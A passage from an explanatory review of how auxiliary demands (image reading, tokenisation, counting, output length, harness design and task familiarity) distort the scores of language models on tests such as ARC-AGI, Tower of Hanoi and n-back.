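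Some of the unintended rules relied on the digits that stood for colours, which someone looking at the picture would not see. For the puzzle about the top and bottom objects, Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead looked for the least frequent colours and took the second smallest of their numbers, which happened to give the right answer.

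To test how far models depend on the digits, Beger and colleagues replaced them with symbols such as "!" and "?" in two sets of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each version. Its scores fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67% on ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% in both runs to 17% and 13% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suggest that the model had become too closely fitted to the usual digits by training on such puzzles. But grids of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read. Randomly changing which digit stands for which colour would be a better control, because the grids would still consist of digits.

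Sorting rules by hand requires judgement. When four people independently classified 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 85% of the time on average. Each model also attempted a sample of 48 puzzles three times, and its rules fell into the same category every time for only 54–56% of the puzzles it answered. The percentages for whole sets of puzzles were much more stable, so they are better evidence than any single rule.

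A stated rule may also differ from the method the model used, although the rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the answers the researchers checked. The original experimenters collected no rules from people for wrong grids, and about 19% of the rules for correct grids were missing or unclear. Leaving out the missing and unclear rules raises the human share of unintended and incorrect rules from 7% to 9%, still far below o3's 27%. Nobody has tested whether people would also use numerical shortcuts if they saw the puzzles as digits. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may read images much better.

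### The same words as text and as an image

Printing a written question as an image makes a cleaner comparison, because the words stay the same. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, did this with seven models. They also had the models transcribe each image and then solve the transcribed question in a separate step. These are four of the models' scores on grade-school maths problems:

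| Model | Text | Image | Transcribe, then solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |

Qwen3-VL-8B could evidently read the images, since it solved nearly all the problems from its own transcriptions. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the gap to skipped reasoning. When the question was an image, most of the models left out the intermediate steps and wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter. When they trained two open models on images paired with the reasoning those models had written for text, the image scores rose to match or exceed the text scores.

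The results for the other two models in the table show that text is not always the fairest form. Pixtral scored 3.8% on text, but 75.9% when it transcribed the image and solved the problem within one answer, so it could do arithmetic that the plain text version did not reveal. GPT-5.2 had no trouble with images, but lost 28 points when it had to transcribe them first. A step such as transcription can therefore remove an auxiliary demand for one model and add one for another.

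The size of the gap also depends on the image. Changing the font altered accuracy by up to 38 points, and a handwriting font lowered it the most. Yet two models misread only 1–6% of the words when transcribing handwritten samples, and these errors did not predict which questions they got wrong. For questions about scientific papers, most models did better with images of the original pages than with plain text. GPT-5.2 scored 77% with the images and 52% with the text. Sun and colleagues suggest that training had made the models familiar with real documents. A gap measured with artificial images therefore may not apply to scanned pages.

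*Same Content, Different Answers* (Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same questions presented as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. To control for reading errors, it counted only questions that a model had transcribed perfectly. The share of questions with the same answer in all three forms ranged from 6.6% for the smallest DeepSeek model to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. On a set of maths problems with open answers, Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 85.9% in at least one form but only 36.7% in all three. Testing in only one form would have missed many problems that Phi-4 could solve, though three attempts also give a model more chances to succeed.

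Most models did best with text. Many of the questions came from published tests, so the models might have seen them as text during training. The researchers therefore also wrote new systems of equations using only digits and the letters A to E. Most models could transcribe these perfectly, but their answers still differed between text and images, which earlier exposure to the questions can't explain. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 87% as text and 75% as images, while the small InternVL3-2B solved 14% as text and 33% as images.

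*TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in written questions with pictures of the things they name, and the models' accuracy fell by 13.5 points with one picture and by about 20 with more. Pictures also make the input longer, so the paper includes a matched control that keeps the original words and adds blank white images of the same size. It concludes that the extra length doesn't explain the drop. The drop was smaller in models trained to reason, but changing the prompt did not reduce it.

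### Visual information that does not reach the answer

Models that accept images usually have a vision encoder, a separate part that turns a picture into lists of numbers for the language model. If the encoder loses a detail, the language model can't recover it. Researchers can check for this by reading the encoder's output directly. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that simple classifiers could solve two tasks from this output, one with circles and one with line charts, although the full models did poorly on both.

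In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison on a wider range of tasks. In one task, the model sees two photographs of the same scene, taken from different viewpoints or in different light. The first has one marked point and the second has four, and the model must choose which of the four matches the first. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its numbers for the marked point with its numbers for each option and chose the most similar option. With an encoder called DINOv2, this method was right 81.9% of the time. A full model built on the same encoder was right 17.0% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

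The models also tended to choose the same letters when the researchers replaced the photographs with a blank image, which suggests they were largely ignoring the pictures. Fu and colleagues then trained different parts of the models on 5,000 examples of each task. On most tasks, training the language model helped more than training the encoder, because the encoder's output already contained the information but the language model wasn't using it well.

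Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, proposed that models have trouble comparing things they can't name. They asked models to match a shape in one image to its copy in another. Some shapes had familiar names, such as "star", and others were random squiggles. Qwen3-VL-2B matched 54.1% of the familiar shapes and 29.0% of the squiggles when it answered directly. Comparing its internal states for the shapes gave the right match for 100% of the familiar shapes and 74.2% of the squiggles. Reasoning in words raised its score on familiar shapes to 97.3% but did not help with squiggles.

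Models improved when the researchers taught them invented names for the squiggles. They improved more with direct training on the matching task, so the names weren't necessary.

Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, argues that this comparison of internal states is unfair because it uses the exact locations of the shapes, which a model has to find for itself when it answers. The comparison could also succeed by comparing pixels, because the matching shapes were identical copies. The objection about locations also applies to Fu and colleagues' matching test.

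Zhang instead trained a probe, a small classifier, to read information from the model's internal states at the position where the model produces its answer. He also corrected the model's answers for any general preference among the letters. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe found the right squiggle 64% of the time, compared with 41% for the model's answers. After the correction for letter preferences, the gap was 21 points for squiggles and 19 for familiar shapes. Names raised both the model's score and the probe's, but did not close the gap.

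The model also did better on the separate steps of the familiar-shape task than on the whole task. It could name the marked shape, and when given a name it could always find the letter next to that shape. Multiplying its success rates on these two steps gives about 82%, but it answered only 63% of the full questions correctly. Testing each step alone would therefore have overestimated how well the model could combine them.

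Zhang found a different problem when models had to match the same part of two different objects, such as two animals' legs. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 43.8% of these questions correctly, and the probe at the answer position did no better. Comparing the internal states for the marked regions did 16 points better than the probe. These states contained useful information about each region, but the model had not compared the regions well enough to find the match. With the copied shapes, the result of the comparison had reached the answer position, but the model did not use it.

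Finding information in a model's internal states is therefore weaker evidence of a concept than a correct answer in another form. The image file also contains everything needed to match two identical shapes, but it has no concept of sameness. In Zhang's experiments, strengthening the signal the probe had read changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the model was not using that signal for its answers. But training only the 16 to 32 small components that compare the images raised scores on matching object parts by 25 to 28 points. This training changed just 0.02% of the model's parameters, which suggests that most of what the task required was already in place.

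Some of the older failures have also become much less severe. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 77% of Zhang's questions about two views of the same scene. The older model that Fu and colleagues tested scored 17%, though on different questions.

### Answers lost in translation

A model may work out an answer and then fail to express it in the language the tester wants. Bafna, Li and colleagues (*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, 2025) looked for such failures when models translate single words. They translated 400 English words into 36 languages, then asked two 8-billion-parameter models, Aya 23 and Llama 3.1, to translate from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into each of the 36 languages.

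A model computes its internal states in stages called layers, and normally only the last layer's states become token probabilities. The researchers used a method called the logit lens to convert the states of earlier layers into words as well. If a model had to translate the Spanish word for "cat" into Marathi, an earlier layer might give "cat" in English or French. They counted the meaning as found if any of these layers gave the right word in any language except the source language.

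They then measured how many of the final errors came after the model had found the meaning:

share lost in translation = (meanings found − correct final answers) / wrong final answers

Suppose a model finds the meaning of 80 words out of 100 but translates only 30 correctly. The share of errors it makes after finding the meaning is (80 − 30)/70, or 71%. In the other 29%, it failed to find the meaning.

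More than half the errors were lost in translation in 65% of the language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama. The share of errors lost this way reached 91% when Llama translated from Spanish into Marathi. The language of the question also mattered. Aya found the meaning of about 85% of the Spanish words but only 25% of the Telugu ones. Only 18% of its errors from Telugu were lost in translation. Most came from failing to understand the words, so letting it answer in another language would not have helped much.

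The method probably overstates the losses. Any of several earlier layers could succeed in any of dozens of languages, while the final answer had to match a listed translation in one language. The lists came from Google Translate, and although the researchers inspected them, a correct Marathi word missing from the list would count as an error. In a small check with four language pairs, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model found about as many meanings as the smaller model and translated more of them correctly, but the share lost in translation remained high. Bafna and colleagues also warn that the result may not extend to longer texts, where correct intermediate answers are harder to define.

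Knowing the Marathi word for "cat" is the target concept in a test of Marathi vocabulary, but it is an auxiliary demand in a test of whether a model knows what a cat is. To remove that demand, a tester can accept an answer in any language or let the model choose from a set of pictures. The tester can also ask the question in a language the model understands well, so that trouble understanding the question isn't mistaken for not knowing what a cat is.

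### Letters hidden inside tokens

Spelling questions add a demand that people hardly notice. A language model receives text as numbers that stand for tokens, rather than as individual letters. OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into three tokens, the last of which is "berry". To count the r's, it must have learned which letters each token contains. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the number of r's in 7,790 words and found that it often failed.

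A model that miscounts the letters in a word may not know the letters, or it may count them badly. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) isolates the first problem by asking models to spell words, so that "token" becomes "t o k e n". It uses only words that are a single token, because a word like "tokens" might reach the model as "token" and "s", and the model could then give the last letter without knowing how to spell "token".

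To test counting instead, a tester can put spaces between the letters, which usually makes each one a separate token. The model then has to count the r's in "s t r a w b e r r y" without recalling the spelling. The same change would give away the answer in a spelling test. For tests of other concepts, it is simpler to avoid letters. For example, researchers studied answer formats with a task that involves joining the last letters of four names. A model has to know how each name is spelled as well as follow the instructions. A question about the order of the names would not require spelling.

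A model that writes out its thinking can add the spaces itself by spelling the word before counting. This makes the task easier, but the model still has to know the word's letters.

### Asking about points instead of asking for a drawing

To draw a map in text, a model has to know where the continents are, but it also has to plan the whole picture, turn it into characters or drawing commands and keep the parts in proportion. In *how does a blind model see the earth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an author called henry avoided these extra demands by giving models one pair of coordinates at a time and asking whether the place was land or water. Willison (2025), in *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*, quotes the prompt, which told the model to say only "Land" or "Water".

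Where possible, henry used the probabilities of the two words to calculate how strongly the model favoured land:

land score = P(Land) / (P(Land) + P(Water))

If "Land" has a probability of 0.6 and "Water" 0.2, the score is 0.75. For models that don't reveal their probabilities, he usually asked four times and used the share of "Land" answers. A program coloured each point on a map by its score. Most maps had one point for every two degrees of latitude and longitude, which meant about 16,000 questions. The model never saw the map, so it could not adjust one answer to fit the others.

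The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, answered "Land" everywhere. At 7 billion parameters, separate masses appeared roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be, and larger models produced recognisable continents. The smaller models' maps had smooth, rounded shapes instead of spots around well-known cities. This suggested to henry that the models had learned something about the Earth's general layout rather than just repeating the coordinates of places in their training data. But training data may also include large tables of coordinates, and a model could fill in the gaps between those points.

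Readers pointed out that the new test has its own auxiliary demand, knowledge of coordinates. A person might draw a good map from memory but have no idea what lies at 15 degrees north and 12 degrees east. One reader had asked GPT-4 in 2023 to write code that drew maps of individual countries, and thought that some of the results showed more geographical knowledge than the land-or-water questions had. Another suggested asking what lies a certain distance north and east of Paris, which would require less knowledge of coordinates but add a calculation.

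Further training can also change the map even when the developers' data still describe the same geography. A version of Qwen2.5 trained for programming produced a much worse map than the ordinary version built on the same base model. The programming version may have lost some geographical knowledge, or it may just have become worse at answering questions about coordinates. Asking both versions which continents border an ocean, or which of two cities is further north, would help show which happened.

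## Counting, long outputs and the use of tools

A model can know a rule and still fail to apply it, especially when a task involves counting or many steps. Researchers have tried to remove these demands by letting models run programs or asking for shorter answers, but critics have objected that both changes can do part of the task for the model.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change into another and has to make the same change to a third. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m, because the last letter moves forward by one. Webb, Holyoak and Lu's *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) compared GPT-3 with 57 students on such puzzles. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types, and the researchers concluded that it could reason by analogy without training on the task.

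Damian Hodel and Jevin West suspected that GPT-3 was imitating similar puzzles in its training data, so they shuffled the alphabet. In one puzzle, the alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t and later contains the stretch q a h v g m.

In one puzzle with a shuffled alphabet, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. In this alphabet, m comes two places after v and t comes two places after f, so the answer is k w b t. GPT-3 did much worse than people on most kinds of shuffled-alphabet puzzle.

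Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried many alphabets, some with a few letters out of place and some made of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% and did about equally well with every alphabet. GPT-4 averaged 45%, and its scores fell as the alphabets became stranger. Like Hodel and West, Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models relied on similarity to their training data and lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

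Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet adds an auxiliary demand. They argued that the solver must work out each letter's position to see how v and m are related, and that language models count badly. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. Without being told to, it wrote code that looked up the letters' positions, and then did about as well as people.

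The researchers' controls support this explanation. Plain GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles. The version with code solved 22.5% when they told it not to run any, so the improvement came from running programs, not from another difference between the versions. Letting GPT-4 reason in writing helped, but less than code did. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were, it was right only 10.8% of the time, although the answer was never more than two places in either direction.

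Ten puzzles in Webb and colleagues' 2024 preprint provide more direct evidence. Each required extending a string with a letter two places further on. GPT-4 used code to measure the interval in only one puzzle, the only one it solved. In the other nine, it wrongly treated the next letter as the right one.

Lewis and Mitchell answered that solving these puzzles only requires understanding what it means for one letter to follow another in the new order. The solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter. GPT-4 seemed to understand this kind of ordering, since it named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time.

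These results are compatible with GPT-4's poor score on intervals. To name the letter after f, the model must apply a relation given in the question, while to measure the distance from v to m, it must find the relation. An analogy requires both. GPT-4 therefore seems to have had trouble finding the relation, but finding relations is arguably what a test of analogy is meant to measure. If so, looking up the positions was only partly an auxiliary demand, and the code did some of the reasoning as well as the counting.

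A related objection is that the code turns an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one. Once GPT-4 has the positions, it only has to detect that 12, 13, 14, 15 has become 12, 13, 14, 17. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them as familiar ones, and that GPT-4 did this on its own. This is a good answer to the charge of imitation, but the result shows that GPT-4 could find the pattern in numbers and leaves open whether it could have found it in the letters if it had been better at counting.

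In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave 1,200 puzzles of the same kind to five models newer than GPT-4. They do not mention giving the models a code tool.

| Model | Intervals of one | Intervals of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
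| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models beat the human average of 51.5% on the puzzles with intervals of two. GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on the easier set even at its lowest thinking setting. The shuffled alphabet is therefore no longer an obstacle for the best models, though it isn't clear from the scores whether they improved at counting, analogy or both.

Some of the remaining errors may be valid answers that the answer key did not include. On puzzles with intervals of two that required repairing a faulty sequence, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% and GLM-5.3 scored 7%. GPT-4 with code had failed all ten such puzzles in Webb and colleagues' preprint, but each of its answers followed a rule that also fitted the example. Long and colleagues accepted only the expected answer and did not check for other valid rules.

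### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A short rule solves it for any number of discs. The player moves all but the largest disc to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it. With n discs this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

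In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked models that think before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, to solve disc puzzles by listing every move. A single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The models solved small versions but failed almost completely beyond a certain size. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight discs and almost none with nine. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also began to think less, though they had plenty of tokens left.

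The researchers then put the algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it, but they still failed at about the same number of discs. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding a solution.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the test, arguing that the models ran out of room for their answers. His comment began as a joke, and Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of it. The first version assumed that a model would rewrite the full list of moves at every step, which would limit it to six or seven discs, close to where the models had failed. Readers pointed out that models write the list only once. At about ten tokens per move, eight discs take 2,550 tokens, and twelve discs fit within the 64,000 that the models had.

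In the revised version, Lawsen says that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may explain some failures on large puzzles. A model that stops early would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves, but Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically within the first 50 of the 255 needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs.

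Lawsen was right about another puzzle in the study, the river crossing. Pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the researchers had marked the models wrong for not finding one. They later dropped these cases and pointed out that models already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), a follow-up study, used only the Tower of Hanoi, partly because it has a solution at every size.

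Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, instead of listing the 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Asking for a program avoids the long output, but a model can pass by recalling a standard program, because the Tower of Hanoi is a common programming exercise. A puzzle with an unusual extra rule, for which no standard program exists, would better test whether the model understands the method.

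Familiarity also complicates the finding that supplying the algorithm didn't help. If the models already knew the algorithm, putting it in the prompt removed no obstacle. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule this out with a less familiar puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap ends along a row, and supplying an algorithm didn't help there either. However, that algorithm was to try the possible moves and back up from dead ends. The models still had to search for the solution, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether they could follow a known series of steps.

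### How small errors add up

Even a very low error rate per move can ruin a long solution. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes t moves with probability pᵗ. For the Tower of Hanoi, this gives:

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
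| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

A model with 99% accuracy per move would look fairly capable with five discs and incapable with ten, though it knew the same rule in both cases. Increasing accuracy per move from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely change the score on a test of single moves, but it would raise success with ten discs from 36% to 90%.

This calculation explains why scores can collapse without any loss of understanding, but it doesn't fit all the results. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come at about the same point regardless of the number of discs. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs and failed before move 50 with twelve. Small errors also can't explain the failures on the river crossing puzzle, because a model with 99% accuracy per move would complete 11 moves about 90% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues suggest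 that models had seen few examples of that puzzle in training.

Random token sampling isn't the main cause either. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it failed at eight discs instead of nine.

A model can make a wrong move because it chose badly or because it lost track of the discs. To tell these apart, *LEAD* (2026) supplies the best strategy and asks the model for each move and the resulting position. If the model records the position wrongly, its next move may be right for the position it wrote down but wrong for the real one. In another version of the test, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move, so mistakes in its earlier output can't mislead it.

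### Testing execution alone

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a task designed to need no planning and no outside knowledge. Models were given a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more of the words and had to add their numbers to a running total. If "grape" is 12 and "chair" is −5, a model given "grape" and then "chair" in the next turn should answer 12 and then 7.

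All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But with one word per turn and no thinking, even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make an error within 15 turns. Larger models went longer without an error, even though the prompt contained all the knowledge the task required.

The models also became less accurate as they went on, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. Sinha and colleagues suspected that a model's mistakes made further mistakes more likely, because it had learned in training to continue text as it began. To test this, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models remained nearly perfect, so the length of the conversation was not their main problem.

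Thinking removed this effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models without thinking, deleting the earlier history helped. A long test can therefore underestimate a model for a reason unrelated to the difficulty of any one step. Testers can check for this by restarting the model from a correct position.

The researchers also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models tested managed more than six. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 would need an accuracy of about 99.99% per word to reach 2,176. That accuracy would also be enough to solve most ten-disc Hanoi puzzles.

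The comparison with Hanoi is only rough, because a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, whereas each Hanoi move depends on the position left by the last one. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in the Apple study knew the plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. Their own experiment makes this plausible, since it shows that models can fail at execution even when they have the plan, but it did not test the Tower of Hanoi.

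### How far models can count

Counting identical items requires even less than adding numbers from a list. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings such as "a, a, a" and asked how many items there were. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median was 50 items, the highest was 627, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317.

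Counting accuracy stays high up to a limit and then drops sharply, whereas the formula for small errors predicts a gradual decline. Claude Fable 5 made only a few isolated mistakes before 317 items and then failed within a narrow range. If it had a constant chance of a slip at each item and was right half the time at 317 items, it would be right only about 80% of the time at 100. In the typical model, accuracy dropped from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch about a tenth as long as its capacity, so a test that used only short strings would show no sign of the limit.

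Dai and Fan compared 77 models with thinking on and off and found that the median change in counting capacity was zero, though thinking typically used 224 times as many tokens. They suggest that written notes are of little use when all the items look the same, because a model that writes "40 so far" has no way to mark which item it had reached. Three of the models could carry out other long tasks at up to several times their counting capacity. In those tasks, each intermediate result had a name or place.

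Gemini 3.7 Flash was often wrong by exactly 100, as if it had counted the tens and units correctly but lost a hundred. It made the same mistake when the researchers asked for the answer in words or as separate digits, so the mistake did not come from writing the number in the final answer. But the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it may have made the slip there.

How far a model can count also depends on what it is counting. One leading model counted up to 89 letters when commas separated them, but only 19 when section signs (§) did. Dai and Fan point out that a counter that worked on abstract items would do equally well with any symbol. The model may therefore lack a fully general method of counting, but failing at 20 items separated by section signs doesn't mean it can't count to 20. Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the items, differences between the models accounted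 for 77% of the variation in how far they could count, while the way the items were written accounted for only 6%.

Some older models miscount lists of different words at much shorter lengths. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B was right at most a quarter of the time at some odd lengths. Its wrong answers tended to be 12 for lists of 11 words and 14 for lists of 15. A probe of its internal states gave the right length far more often than the model did. *RepProbe* (2026) found a similar gap in models that count repeated actions in videos.

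These limits also affect tests that are not about counting. A model may lose count and give the wrong answer when asked about the fortieth item in a list, or about which of two long lists has more entries. Numbering the items in the prompt or letting the model count with a program removes most of this difficulty.

### Scores that depend on the set-up

Results on tests that require a series of actions also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the task. The harness determines which tools and how much of its earlier work the model can access. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, shows how much this can matter. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with the number people need.

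In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test run by ARC Prize with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard harness. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize's report on the previous model, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, explains the two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one.

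The gap was much larger when the model did less thinking. At the lowest thinking setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapted one, probably because a model that loses its reasoning has to work out the game again before each action, which takes a lot of thinking. But with thinking set to "none", the scores were still far apart, at 35.2% and 96.7%. If that setting turns off hidden reasoning, keeping the reasoning can't explain this gap, and the way the adapted harness handles long conversations probably does.

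OpenAI had raised the issue with an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that the standard harness of the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company has an obvious interest in higher scores. The comparison also changes both settings at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

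Neither setting tells the model anything about the rules of a game. If ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test whether a model can learn a new game, losing its earlier reasoning is an auxiliary demand that human players didn't face. If it is also meant to test whether a model can decide what to write down, that loss is part of the test. ARC Prize wants the standard harness to give every company's models the same simple conditions, and believes that a future system with general intelligence should succeed under them. It now publishes both scores, so readers can choose the one that fits their question.

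Access to code changes the test further. In another harness, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs. It first built a program to find routes through a maze game with guards, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. GPT-4's results with code on the shuffled alphabet should be read the same way, although those programs mostly just looked up letter positions.

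## Teaching every model the task before the test

A student who has practised with past papers may beat one who knows the subject equally well but has never seen the exam. Language models differ in the same way because developers train them on different data. Task familiarity is how well a model's training prepared it for a kind of test, apart from the knowledge tested. It affects d, the chance in the earlier formula that a model meets the auxiliary demands. If two models each have the concept with probability 0.8, but d is 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other, their expected scores are 72% and 40% on a test where guessing can't produce correct answers.

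Researchers can reduce such gaps with clearer instructions, worked examples in the prompt, or training on the task. The more help they give, the greater the risk that they also teach the concept.

### Understanding the n-back task

The n-back task is a common test of working memory. A participant sees letters one at a time and decides whether each matches the letter n steps earlier. In 2024, Gong and colleagues gave the task to GPT-3.5, and its scores fell sharply as n rose from 1 to 3. They concluded that the model had a working memory limit of about three items, similar to people's.

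Hu and Lewis (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that some models hadn't understood the task. They asked models to name the earlier letter as well as say whether it matched. In the 2-back task, the right answer to the last letter of k, a, k is "k and k are identical". A model that answers "k and a are different" is comparing each letter with the one just before it, which is the 1-back task. All the models received instructions and a worked example of 24 letters with the right answers. The table gives the share of earlier letters that four of them named correctly:

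| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The researchers then compared the probabilities that three of the models gave to 1-back, 2-back and 3-back answers. On the 2-back task, Qwen 1.5 14B gave the highest probability to the 1-back answers, even after the worked example. Gemma 2 27B did the same when it had only the instructions, but switched to the 2-back answers when it also had the example. Llama 3.1 70B gave the highest probability to the 2-back answers from the instructions alone.

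Gemma also had trouble keeping to the task. It gave mostly 2-back answers at first, but 1-back answers became more common about halfway through the 24 letters. When Hu and Lewis filled its history with 1-back answers, it became more likely to keep giving them, much as models in the adding task made more errors after seeing earlier errors.

More practice had mixed effects. On the 10-back task, Llama named 57% of the letters correctly after an ordinary worked example and 72% after examples of every version from 1-back to 10-back. But short practice rounds with feedback, which are closer to how psychologists prepare people, lowered its 3-back score from 93% to 62%. In ten attempts, Qwen never got two practice rounds in a row right.

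These results don't rule out a memory limit. A model that understands the task but can't find the letter two steps back might also use the previous one instead, and Hu and Lewis conclude only that misunderstanding was part of the problem. They also asked models to recite the most recent letters before each answer. Even the weakest models improved greatly, but the researchers treated this as a different task because reciting the letters removes much of the need to remember them.

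### How much a few examples can do

Worked examples can also make a large difference on tests that need more knowledge. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much information a base model needs to reach a given score. They looked for the shortest program that could adapt the model to reach that score, where a program might contain a prompt, training data or changes to the parameters. They did not count the model's size as part of the program's length.

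On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. The shortest programs mostly contained prompts with worked examples. The full text of these prompts was longer than the program sizes suggest, because the researchers compressed it using the model's own predictions, and text the model predicts well takes up few bits. The compressed size therefore measures how much in the prompt was new to the model, and 545 bytes is far too little to teach arithmetic and English from scratch.

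Getting the best score could take a much larger program. SmolLM3 3B kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, so a low score after a few examples may understate what a model can do.

### Giving every model the same training

Some developers include exam-style questions in their training data, or choose the data according to how well the resulting models score on popular tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. It differs from training on the test's own questions, which is cheating. The paper compares it to training at high altitude, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban this, and other athletes took it up.

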